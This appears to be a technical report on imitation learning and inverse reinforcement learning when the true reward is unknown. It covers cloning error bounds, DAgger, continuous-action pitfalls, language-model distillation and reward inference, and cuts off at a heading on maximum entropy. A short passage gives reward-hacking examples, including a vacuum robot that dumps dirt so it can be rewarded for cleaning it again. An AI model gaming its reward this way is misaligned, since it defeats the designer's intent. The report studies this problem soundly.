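# Imitation learning when the true reward is unknown

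## What does it mean to learn from demonstrations without a reward?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns how to act from recordings of an expert performing a task. In the closely related field of reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error and receives a number, the reward, for each step it takes. An imitation learning agent receives no reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, gives car driving and conversational systems as typical uses, because people can demonstrate both but a good reward function for either is hard to design. Imitation learning is sometimes called apprenticeship learning or learning from demonstration.

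Some behaviour is still better than other behaviour when the learner receives no reward. A robot that copies its owner's movements and ruins the carpet has done badly, even if nothing measured the damage. In imitation learning, the learner therefore has to meet a standard that it never sees.

### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken.

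The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, and a policy's value is its expected return. Many authors multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count more and endless tasks still have finite sums. Murphy notes that for tasks of known length, one can set $\gamma = 1$ and ignore discounting.

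A robot has to get from one side of a room to the other, with a rug in between. It can cross the rug in 2 steps or go round it in 4. The true reward is −1 for every step and −10 for crossing the rug, so crossing returns −12 and going round returns −4. The robot's only choice is at the start, so a single number describes its policy, the probability of going round.

Demonstrations are recordings of an expert's states and actions, without rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) represents them either as whole trajectories, each with a context such as a task description, or as separate state-action pairs. The expert can be a person, an existing controller, a set of historical logs, or a mixture of several experts. Many methods assume that the expert acts optimally, but "expert" by itself means only whoever or whatever produced the demonstrations.

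The rest of this report uses two data sets for the rug example. In data set A, the expert always goes round the rug. In data set B, the expert goes round it nine times in ten and crosses it one time in ten, for an average return of 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−12) = −4.8. The learner sees the routes but not the returns, and nothing in data set B marks the crossings as worse than the detours.

One more definition explains why learning from such data can work at all. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ of a policy is how often the policy visits each state-action pair in an episode (with discounting, later visits count for less). A policy's value is then a weighted sum:

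$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The policy and the environment fix the frequencies, and the reward supplies only the weights. For the rug, two frequencies are enough.

| Policy | Steps per episode | Rug crossings per episode | True return | Return without the rug penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 2 | 1 | −12 | −2 |
| Always go round (expert A) | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Go round nine times in ten (expert B) | 3.8 | 0.1 | −4.8 | −3.8 |

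Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under any reward of this form, even if nobody has written that reward down. Murphy notes that a policy whose state-action frequencies are close to the expert's will therefore receive similar long-term reward. A robot that reproduces expert A's 4 steps and 0 crossings earns the same return as expert A, whatever the penalties are. A robot that reproduces expert B's behavior also occasionally crosses the rug.

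The natural measure of an imitator is its regret to the expert, meaning the expert's expected return minus the imitator's, under the true reward. A perfect copy of expert B has regret 0. A robot that always crosses has regret 7.2 to expert B, and one that always goes round has regret −0.8, so it does better than the expert. The learner can't compute any of these values because it doesn't know the reward.

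### Why people demonstrate instead of writing a reward

Reinforcement learning requires someone to specify the reward $R$. Gammelli and colleagues warn that this is hard to do well, and that an optimiser can exploit the resulting function in ways its designer did not want. The last column of the table gives a small example. A designer who thinks only about time sets the reward to −1 per step and forgets the rug. The best policy is then to cross the rug, which returns −2 under that reward but −12 under the true reward. Reward misspecification is this kind of difference between the reward the agent optimises and the true reward. It can also happen when the designer remembers the rug but sets its penalty too low. With a penalty of 1, the robot still crosses, because −3 is higher than −4.

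In a well-known textbook example, a vacuum-cleaning robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its optimal policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up. The designer rewarded an activity that usually goes with a clean floor, but this policy maximises the reward without keeping the floor clean.

Driving is also difficult because it may be hard to say exactly how to trade off its different goals. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses it as an example of this problem. A driver wants a safe following distance, a decent speed and not too many lane changes. Drivers balance these goals without being able to state how much weight each one gets. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that engineers often spend significant effort tweaking a reward until the optimal policy performs the task they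 had in mind. These engineers check the reward against behaviour they can already recognise as right. Demonstrations let them use that knowledge from the start.

A robot that learns by trial and error may also injure people or damage expensive equipment nearby as it explores. Demonstrations don't require this exploration.

For these reasons, imitation appeals to people who worry about misspecified rewards in general. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a chapter of an AI-safety textbook, presents it as a response to this problem. The hope is that a system trained on demonstrations will reach the objective in the way the demonstrator intended, but the chapter warns that this can fail. Its example of imitation learning in language models is instruction-following, which developers often teach by fine-tuning a model on prompts paired with completions by a human expert.

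Gammelli and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be more effective than imitation when a good simulator makes experience easy and safe to gather. They also expect imitation to perform poorly when the expert is inconsistent or not very good. Demonstrations take time to collect, and a robot may be unable to execute some of them because a human arm can do things that a robot's arm cannot.

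### Three things called "the true reward"

"True reward" can mean what the expert is pursuing, what the designer would endorse, or a benchmark's hidden score. A guarantee about one may not hold for the others.

Abbeel and Ng treat the expert as trying to maximise an unknown reward that is a linear combination of known features, much as the rug reward combines a count of steps with a count of crossings. Their algorithm may never recover that reward, but it reaches performance close to the expert's, as measured by that same reward. The result does not address whether anyone else should want what the expert wants.

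The designer may well want something different from what the demonstrator wants. If the demonstrator is in a hurry and does not care about the rug, a method that recovers their reward perfectly has recovered the wrong reward for the rug's owner. Even a demonstrator who shares the designer's aims can pursue them badly. In data set B, the one crossing in ten may be a slip by someone who cares about the rug, or a deliberate choice by someone who occasionally cares more about time, and the recorded routes are the same in both cases. CeSIA's chapter calls the general version of this problem the "easy goal inference problem": given complete access to a person's behaviour in every situation, find a reasonable representation of what that person wants. Despite the name, the chapter reports little progress on the general case.

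In the remaining sense, which comes from benchmarks, researchers know the reward for a simulated task but withhold it from the learner, then use it to grade the result. This fits the definition in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the reward function measures the system's performance and the learner does not know it. In one of its examples, a driver's performance depends on the distance between cars through an unknown polynomial. A hidden reward conveniently gives researchers a number to grade with, but somebody wrote it, so it can be as misspecified as any other written reward. For example, a simulator that grades the rug robot only on arrival time will rank crossing the rug first.

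From here on, "the true reward" on its own means the reward by which the behaviour ought to be judged. In the rug example, that reward is −1 per step and −10 for crossing the rug, by stipulation. The example does not specify whether expert B is pursuing that reward badly or something else well.

### Two routes to a policy

The direct route goes from demonstrations to a policy. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's actions from the expert's states. The designer collects demonstrations, picks a type of model (a neural network, say), picks a loss that measures how far the model's actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the model until the loss is small. Murphy writes the objective as

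$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{expert}}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{expert}}(s) \,\|\, \pi(s)\big)\right]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions over actions agree and grows as they come apart. With enough data, cloning gives a robot that goes round every time from data set A, and nine times in ten from data set B. No reward appears anywhere in the procedure, and the expert's reasons make no difference to it. The average runs over states that the expert visited, though, and the imitator may end up in others, which is where the error bounds for these methods get interesting.

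The indirect route starts by inferring a reward function from the demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour. The simplest is that the expert acts optimally. IRL looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations under the chosen model, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then finds a policy that scores well on it. In the rug example, the inferred reward would be something like a small penalty for each step and a large one for the rug. If someone later moves the furniture, the robot can use that reward to plan a new path, whereas a cloned policy was trained only to reproduce the old actions. The agent may also find a more efficient way to earn the inferred reward than the expert showed. All of this depends on inferring a suitable reward, and many different rewards can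 explain the same demonstrations.

Success in learning from demonstrations can mean copying the expert, scoring as well as the expert or knowing the reward, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separately measures how far the imitator's distribution of trajectories is from the expert's and how far the estimated reward parameters are from the real ones. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) constructs cases in which an agent can maximise the reward without any demonstrations, but cannot match the distribution of one particular optimal demonstrator however many demonstrations it sees. When many answers are equally correct, a learner can give a correct one without learning which of them its teacher prefers.

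### From ALVINN to Ng and Russell

The standard early example of behaviour cloning is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 simulated images of roads rather than on a human driver's steering. The target for each image was the curve that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. On new simulated images, the network came within two steering units of the correct answer about 90% of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. He planned to train the network later on real images while a person drove.

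In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a neural network trained for roughly five minutes while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour. The camera image was the input, and the person's steering direction was the desired output. Afterwards the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

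Two problems came up straight away. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of how to return there after drifting off. Training on a long straight stretch could also make it lose what it had learned about bends. To correct the drifting, Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the steering direction to match. This produced 14 extra examples of a badly placed van for every real image. For the straight stretches, he kept a varied stock of 200 recent scenes and trained on all of them. Most of the lessons in recovery therefore came from geometry and the programmer's knowledge that the van belonged in the centre of the road, and the human driver had demonstrated none of them.

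Work on inferring rewards goes back further, to control theory. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace it to 1964, when Kalman posed the inverse optimal control problem (given a controller, find the objective for which it is optimal) and solved it for systems with one-dimensional input. In 1994, Boyd and colleagues extended the analysis to the general case of linear systems with quadratic costs. Meanwhile, in 1992, Sammut and colleagues had applied cloning, earlier used for driving, to a flight simulator.

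In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) brought the inverse problem to Markov decision processes. They proposed solving it to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The McGill slides add a practical reason to recover the reward function, which is often a much shorter description of a task than the optimal policy, especially when the task involves planning. Before offering any algorithm, Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always has more than one member, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

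## How do methods that estimate only a policy work, and what do they guarantee?

A method that estimates only a policy doesn't have to choose among the many rewards that could explain the same demonstrations. It has to predict the expert's next action, and the hard part is to keep predicting it well once the learner is acting.

### Behaviour cloning as maximum likelihood

Let an episode last $H$ steps, a number known as the horizon. The probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a particular trajectory $\tau$ is

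$$P^\pi(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\, P(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)$$

The environment supplies the first state and the transitions, and these factors are the same for every policy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the policy that makes the $n$ recorded trajectories most probable is the one that maximises

$$\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

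where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of recorded trajectories and the inner sum runs over the state-action pairs in each one.

This is behaviour cloning with the log loss, which is the negative of that sum. The learner needs neither the reward nor the transition probabilities. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the policy, the log loss is the sample version of the Kullback–Leibler objective in Murphy's formula.

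In the rug example, a policy might be trained on ten episodes from data set B, nine detours and one crossing. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and goes round the rug with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$ and the average loss is 0.693. The slope of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is $p - 0.9 = -0.4$, so raising $\theta$ lowers the loss. A step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to 0.4, $p$ to about 0.60 and the loss to 0.553. Further steps push $p$ towards 0.9, where the slope is zero. The loss there is still 0.325, because no policy can predict which of the ten episodes will be the crossing. With data set A the slope is $p - 1$, so $p$ climbs towards 1.

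A neural network has far more parameters, and each step usually uses a small random batch of the data, but the operations are the same. Each step computes the probabilities of the recorded actions, differentiates the loss, and changes the parameters to make those actions more likely.

### How small errors add up

The rug robot makes one choice per episode, but a car makes many, and each affects what its camera records next. The training loss covers only states the expert visited, so an early mistake can put the car where it has no examples to follow, as happened when ALVINN drifted.

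Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the classical analysis of the problem to a paper that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose that the expert is deterministic, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the imitator picks a different action, averaged over the steps of the expert's own episodes. Let $B$ be the width of the range of possible returns. Until its first mistake, the imitator is exactly where the expert would be, so $\varepsilon$ is the right error rate to use. The chance of at least one mistake in $H$ steps is then at most $H\varepsilon$. After a mistake there is no guarantee of any kind, and the imitator could lose as much as $B$. Therefore

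$$V(\pi_E) - V(\hat\pi) \le B H \varepsilon$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ the imitator. If every step pays a reward between 0 and 1 (theorists call these dense rewards), then $B = H$ and the bound is $H^2\varepsilon$.

If a policy has an error rate of 1% on a 100-step task and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing an episode without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is the entire range of returns, so every possible return satisfies it.

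The actual loss can be smaller than the bound. In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step until the first mistake and nothing afterward, an imitator with a 1% error rate can expect a total of about 63 over 100 steps, so its regret to the expert is about 37. Over 10 steps its regret is only 0.53, so making the task ten times as long makes the regret about 70 times as large. Ross and Bagnell found a problem with just three states in which regret grows quadratically with the number of steps, so the bound can't be improved in general using only the average error rate.

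### An expert on call

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects expert labels for the unlabeled states the learner reaches. The learner runs its current policy, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken there. These pairs join the training data, the learner fits a new policy to everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds of this interactive imitation, the training data contain the learner's typical mistakes along with the right response to each.

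How much this helps depends on how costly a single mistake is. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and letting the expert act from then on. The recoverability parameter is

$$\mu = \max_{s,a,h}\; \big[\,Q_h(s,\pi_E(s)) - Q_h(s,a)\,\big]_+$$

$\mu$ is the largest drop in expected return that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the expert can easily correct the mistake, as when a car drifts slightly towards the edge of its lane, and large when the expert can't, as when the car goes over a cliff. In the rug example with expert A, $\mu$ is 8, the difference between −4 and −12, because no later action can repair the rug.

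The bound for DAgger replaces $B$ with $\mu$. With $\mu = 1$, an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is $1 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 1$ (omitting constants), compared with 100 for cloning. Here the error rate is measured on the states that the learner itself reaches. In the worst case, $\mu$ equals $H$ and the two bounds are the same.

DAgger requires an expert who can answer questions during training. Employing a person to do this may be too expensive, and it is impossible when the only data are old driving logs. $\mu$ also can't be calculated from the demonstrations, because its definition contains the true reward. An engineer may have good reason to think that mistakes in some task are easy to repair, but that judgement assumes something about the reward, and the learner was supposed to work without such assumptions.

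### Matching whole trajectories

The usual conclusion from these bounds was that cloning needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the horizon, while interactive imitation can manage with linear growth. Foster and colleagues showed that much of this gap came from the analysis. Their approach compares entire trajectories and measures the difference with the squared Hellinger distance:

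$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

It is 0 when two distributions agree and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. Because log-loss cloning is maximum likelihood over trajectories, standard statistical theory applies to it. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite class of $|\Pi|$ policies and that this class contains the expert, an assumption known as realizability. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

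$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi_E}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

The return is a function of the trajectory, and any bounded function has nearly the same average under two distributions that are close. So for every reward whose returns span a range of width $B$, the regret relative to the expert is at most $B \cdot D_H$.

Suppose expert B goes round the rug nine times in ten and its imitator does so eight times in ten. The squared distance is about 0.020, so $D_H$ is about 0.142. True returns run from −12 to −4, a range of 8, so the bound on regret is about 1.13. The actual regret is 0.8. Without the rug penalty, returns run from −4 to −2 and the bound is about 0.28. The actual regret is then −0.2, because the imitator's extra crossings save time. The same $D_H$, calculated without using either reward, gives a valid bound for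 both.

The argument doesn't need an optimal expert either. The learner only has to match the expert's distribution, and Foster and colleagues allow the expert to be any policy. Copying expert B's rug crossings therefore counts as success under the bound. A learner that has to succeed under every bounded reward must match the expert's distribution closely, because whenever the two distributions differ, some bounded reward has a different expected value under each.

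The guarantee limits regret only to a fraction of the range $B$, and the demonstrations contain no information about how wide that range is. If the penalty for crossing the rug were 1,000 instead of 10, the demonstrations and the imitator would be the same, but the imitator's regret would be about 100 instead of 0.8. In tasks with rare disasters, even a small fraction of the range may be too much.

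For deterministic experts, Foster and colleagues prove a sharper result, in which regret is at most $4B$ times the squared distance. Combined with the statistical bound, this gives

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8B\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, regret is at most 14% of the range, regardless of the number of steps in the task.

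This result is consistent with the example of the imitator that lost 37 points out of 100. The proof uses the probability that the two policies disagree anywhere in an episode. Until they first disagree, both policies follow the same path, so this probability is the same whichever one is in control, and there is no need to convert an error rate on the expert's states into one on the imitator's. An imitator with a 1% error rate disagrees with the expert somewhere in 63% of 100-step episodes. It therefore fits the expert's trajectories badly, and with enough demonstrations log-loss cloning is unlikely to select it. A 1% error rate is still just as harmful, but under the result's assumptions, the same number of demonstrations gives a much lower error rate per step when the task is longer.

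The horizon can still affect regret through the size of the policy class. $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with $H$ if one network chooses the action at every step, but it does grow if the learner fits a separate policy for each step, and regret under dense rewards is then quadratic in $H$ again. DAgger does improve on this. When the steps share parameters, as in nearly all practical systems, Foster and colleagues show that no method, interactive or otherwise, can beat a regret of order $H/n$ on every problem, even when $\mu = 1$.

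Foster and colleagues still find that asking the expert during training can help. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and the second action can correct whatever happened in the first. A learner with fixed demonstrations has to learn the pattern, but DAgger can get the first step wrong, learn the correction, and match the expert's return after a few episodes. They acknowledge that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows how an available expert can help a learner recover from its own mistakes.

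When the expert randomises, regret falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and scales with a measure of how much the expert's random choices affect the return. Under dense rewards, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon, even with interaction.

### Experiments with longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about horizons in Walker2d, a simulation in which the policy controls a stick figure's joints to make it walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert but started from random weights. The episodes ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the total available did not grow with episode length. In Walker2d, regret depended on the number of demonstrations but hardly on the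 horizon. In BeamRider, regret fell slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because a longer demonstration contains more examples.

In a third task, a small language model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Here, by contrast, regret rose with the length of the sequence. Longer sequences make this task harder, so the expert has to be more complex. The size of the expert's weights also grew with the horizon, which fits this explanation. The effect was similar but milder in a simple driving game.

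These results agree with the theory, but under conditions that favour it. Giving the imitator the same architecture as the expert guarantees realizability, but this is impossible when the expert is a human driver.

### When actions are continuous

The trajectory argument also requires that the imitator can choose exactly the same action as the expert. This is possible when the action is a button press, but generally not when it is a real number, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner estimating a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1 from $n$ noiseless samples. Its typical error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but in the worst case its probability of getting a new value exactly right is zero. On a measure that only counts exact matches, an imitator whose steering is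 always off by a hundredth of a degree disagrees with the expert at every step. The classical bound and the Hellinger bound are therefore both vacuous for deterministic experts with continuous actions.

One might measure the size of the error instead, and hope that small errors have small effects. This ought to work best in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even there it can fail badly. They construct families of problems in which the environment is stable both when left alone and under the expert's control. Supervised learning can reach a small error $\varepsilon_n$ on the expert's states. Yet for any learner that returns a simple policy (one whose action depends smoothly on the current state, apart from noise of a fixed shape), some problem in the family produces an execution error of at least

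$$C \cdot \min\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; c\}$$

where $C$ and $c$ don't depend on the horizon. The multiplier $1.05^H$ is about 131 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own dynamics and expert, and the learner has too little data to tell them apart. Each expert keeps its own environment stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both environments, but it would not imitate either expert. A learner that closely imitates the expert on the demonstrations will destabilise one of the two environments, and its errors will then compound.

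Knowing the reward would not help here, because the learner still would not know the dynamics. The lower bound holds for one fixed cost function across the whole family of problems, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning with access to the cost and inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction. If the environment itself may be unstable, no method that has only the expert's trajectories can avoid exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it uses. However, Simchowitz and colleagues also find that plain cloning works when the expert keeps the system stable and its data are sufficiently spread out around its usual path.

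In a simulation of one of the hard systems, a standard cloned policy drifted further and further from the expert. Sending no control signal gave larger errors at first, but they didn't accumulate, and it eventually did better than every learned policy. These systems are worst cases. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, cloning errors didn't grow this way up to 500 steps.

Action chunking, which robotics engineers already used, turns out to address the problem. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out without looking at the state again until the sequence ends. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that if the environment is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, the imitator's error over the whole trajectory is at most a constant multiple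 of its error on the demonstrations, and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. During each chunk, the environment's own stability damps the deviation before the policy can react to it, which breaks the feedback loop. The guarantee holds only if the robot executes the chunk, not if it predicts several actions and uses only the first. On a difficult simulated tool-hanging task with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply.

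Chunking doesn't help with unstable systems, so Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations for these. They add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but record the action the expert intended. The data then show how the expert recovers from small disturbances, which Pomerleau could only simulate by shifting camera images. Some demonstrations must stay free of noise, because a learner trained only on disturbed trajectories can keep an error that more data won't remove. In simulations of a running robot, one round of noisy collection matched more elaborate interactive methods. On a humanoid, DAgger could do worse, since it gathered its labels while following a bad policy. Adding noise gives the learner examples of recovery without repeatedly querying the expert, but it requires new demonstrations, so existing recordings can't be used.

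Another common approach is to make continuous actions discrete by dividing each one into bins, so that an imitator can again choose exactly the same action as the expert. This introduces a rounding error that remains no matter how many demonstrations are collected. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and a smoothness condition holds, meaning that nearby states lead to similar probabilities over the binned actions. Equal-width bins are relatively safe, but a learned scheme for compressing actions can have a small average error on the expert's data and still violate the smoothness condition, which can make regret large. Cao and Xie also propose a variant that uses a model of the environment and does not need the smoothness condition.

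### Language models and policies that cannot match the expert

Language models choose from a finite vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the problem of exact matching doesn't arise. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment appends that token to the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this correspondence to treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. Supervised fine-tuning, which continues training a model on prompts with written completions, is therefore behaviour cloning with the log loss. The people who wrote the completions are the experts, and the procedure doesn't check whether their answers were good.

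For language the doubtful assumption is realizability. A model of limited size may be unable to represent the distribution of all the text it is trained on. The problem arises in robotics as well, for instance when the expert's action depends on the whole history of the task and the imitator sees only the present state. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much worse than the best available policy the learned one can be. They look for guarantees of the form

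$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi_E}\big) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2\big(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi_E}\big) + \text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

For log-loss cloning, $C$ grows in proportion to the horizon, and extra data cannot prevent this. Suppose the best policy in the class has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert, so its regret is at most 1% of the range of returns. Over 1,000 steps, log-loss cloning may instead settle on a policy with a squared distance of about 0.1, for which the regret bound is about 32% of the range (omitting constants and logarithmic factors). If some policies in the class give zero probability to actions that the expert takes, their log loss is infinite and $C$ may have no finite value.

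The data contain enough information to avoid this. A different estimator keeps $C$ constant, but it is impractical because it has to solve a nested optimisation problem over products of probability ratios along entire trajectories. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method built from separate losses for each step can avoid linear growth in $C$. This growth does little harm in the problem they use for the proof, where the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only $2^{-H}$, which is still tiny when multiplied by $H$. They leave open whether a more realistic example exists. Their result for the ordinary log loss doesn't rely on such a small distance.

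Unlike human demonstrators, a stronger model used as the expert is always available to the learner. On-policy distillation makes use of this by having a student model write its own continuations while a teacher model gives its next-token probabilities at each point the student reaches. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is interactive imitation, with the same basic arrangement as DAgger, whereas fine-tuning a student on text that the teacher wrote in advance is behaviour cloning. Distilling into a smaller student is a natural case in which the policy class doesn't contain the expert. The barrier for step-by-step losses extends to some interactive methods, so being able to query the teacher does not guarantee that the student can avoid it. A student that matched its teacher perfectly would have zero regret relative to the teacher under every reward, including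 those under which the teacher does badly.

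## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations, and can the true one be recovered?

A cloned policy can match the expert perfectly without representing the expert's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer that goal, expressed as a reward. Finding a reward that explains the demonstrations is fairly easy, but many rewards do, and they can lead to different behavior when the environment changes.

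In the rug example, let $p$ now be the penalty for crossing the rug (in the cloning example it was a probability), and suppose the learner is given the reward of −1 for each step. Crossing the rug then has a return of $-2-p$, and going round it has a return of −4.

### Rewards that make the expert optimal

Ng and Russell's basic algorithm assumes that the expert acts optimally, that the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the transition probabilities, and that the reward depends only on the state. Write the reward as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_E$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state. The expert's value in a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

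$$V = R + \gamma P_E V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R$$

The expert is optimal if switching to another action never leads to a better next state on average. For every action $a$, this means

$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Each row is an inequality for one state and one alternative action. $R$ is the only unknown, so the inequalities are linear in the rewards.

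The rug example has one comparison of this kind, between the two routes. Going round is at least as good as crossing if $-4 \ge -2-p$, so $p$ must be at least 2. The routes tie when $p$ is exactly 2, so an expert who strictly prefers the detour must have $p$ above 2. Data set A gives only this lower bound, and a thousand more detours in the same room would not narrow the range.

The zero reward satisfies all of Ng and Russell's inequalities, so the algorithm needs a way to choose among the solutions. It picks the reward under which the expert's actions beat the next best ones by the widest total margin. It also caps the size of every reward and subtracts $\lambda$ times the total size, to favour simple answers. A standard linear-programming solver can solve this problem. For the rug, the margin is $p-2$ and the quantity to maximise is $p-2-\lambda p$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, $p$ goes up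 to the cap. If $\lambda$ is above 1, $p$ drops to 2, where both routes are equally good for the robot. The demonstrations rule out values of $p$ below 2, and the engineer's choice of $\lambda$ and the cap determines which of the remaining values the algorithm picks.

In the original room this hardly matters, because the same route is best for every penalty above 2. Suppose new furniture lengthens the detour to 8 steps, while crossing still takes 2. Going round is now better only when $p$ exceeds 6. Penalties of 3 and 10 explain data set A equally well, but in the new room the best route is to cross if the penalty is 3 and to go round if it is 10.

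More varied demonstrations would help narrow down $p$. An optimal expert with the true penalty of 10 would accept an 11-step detour but not a 13-step one, and those two choices place $p$ between 9 and 11. These bounds hold because the expert is optimal in every room.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm avoids having to choose the right reward. Write the linear reward they assume as $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the known features of a state and the weight vector $w$ has length at most 1. Add up the features over an episode, with discounting, and call the expected totals $\mu(\pi)$. A policy's value is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, and for any such $w$,

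$$|\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\,| \;\le\; \|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|$$

A policy whose totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the true weights are.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its totals. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin. If that margin is below $\varepsilon$, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning method to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and searches for weights again. When it stops, some random mixture of the policies on the list has totals within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's.

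For example, suppose the step cost and the rug penalty are both unknown in data set B. Expert B averages 3.8 steps and 0.1 crossings. Suppose also that the first policy always crosses the rug, taking 2 steps with 1 crossing. The weights that most widely separate the expert from this policy are about +0.89 per step and −0.45 per crossing, so the robot now earns a reward for walking further. Under these weights, the best available policy is to go round every time, taking 4 steps with 0 crossings. No weights can make expert B better than both policies, because its averages are exactly those of going round 90% of the time and crossing 10% of the time. The algorithm stops and mixes the two policies in that proportion.

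The result reproduces expert B exactly, including the crossings, but the only reward the algorithm used rewards each step instead of penalizing it. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee allows this because the reward is only a tool for producing the policy. A robot trained with that reward in a bigger house would wander about.

Later methods made more allowance for experts' mistakes. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues added slack to the margin approach, so that some other policies could beat the expert by a small amount (recounted in Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). Most of the field then moved to a method that predicts how often an expert will make each choice.

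### Maximum entropy

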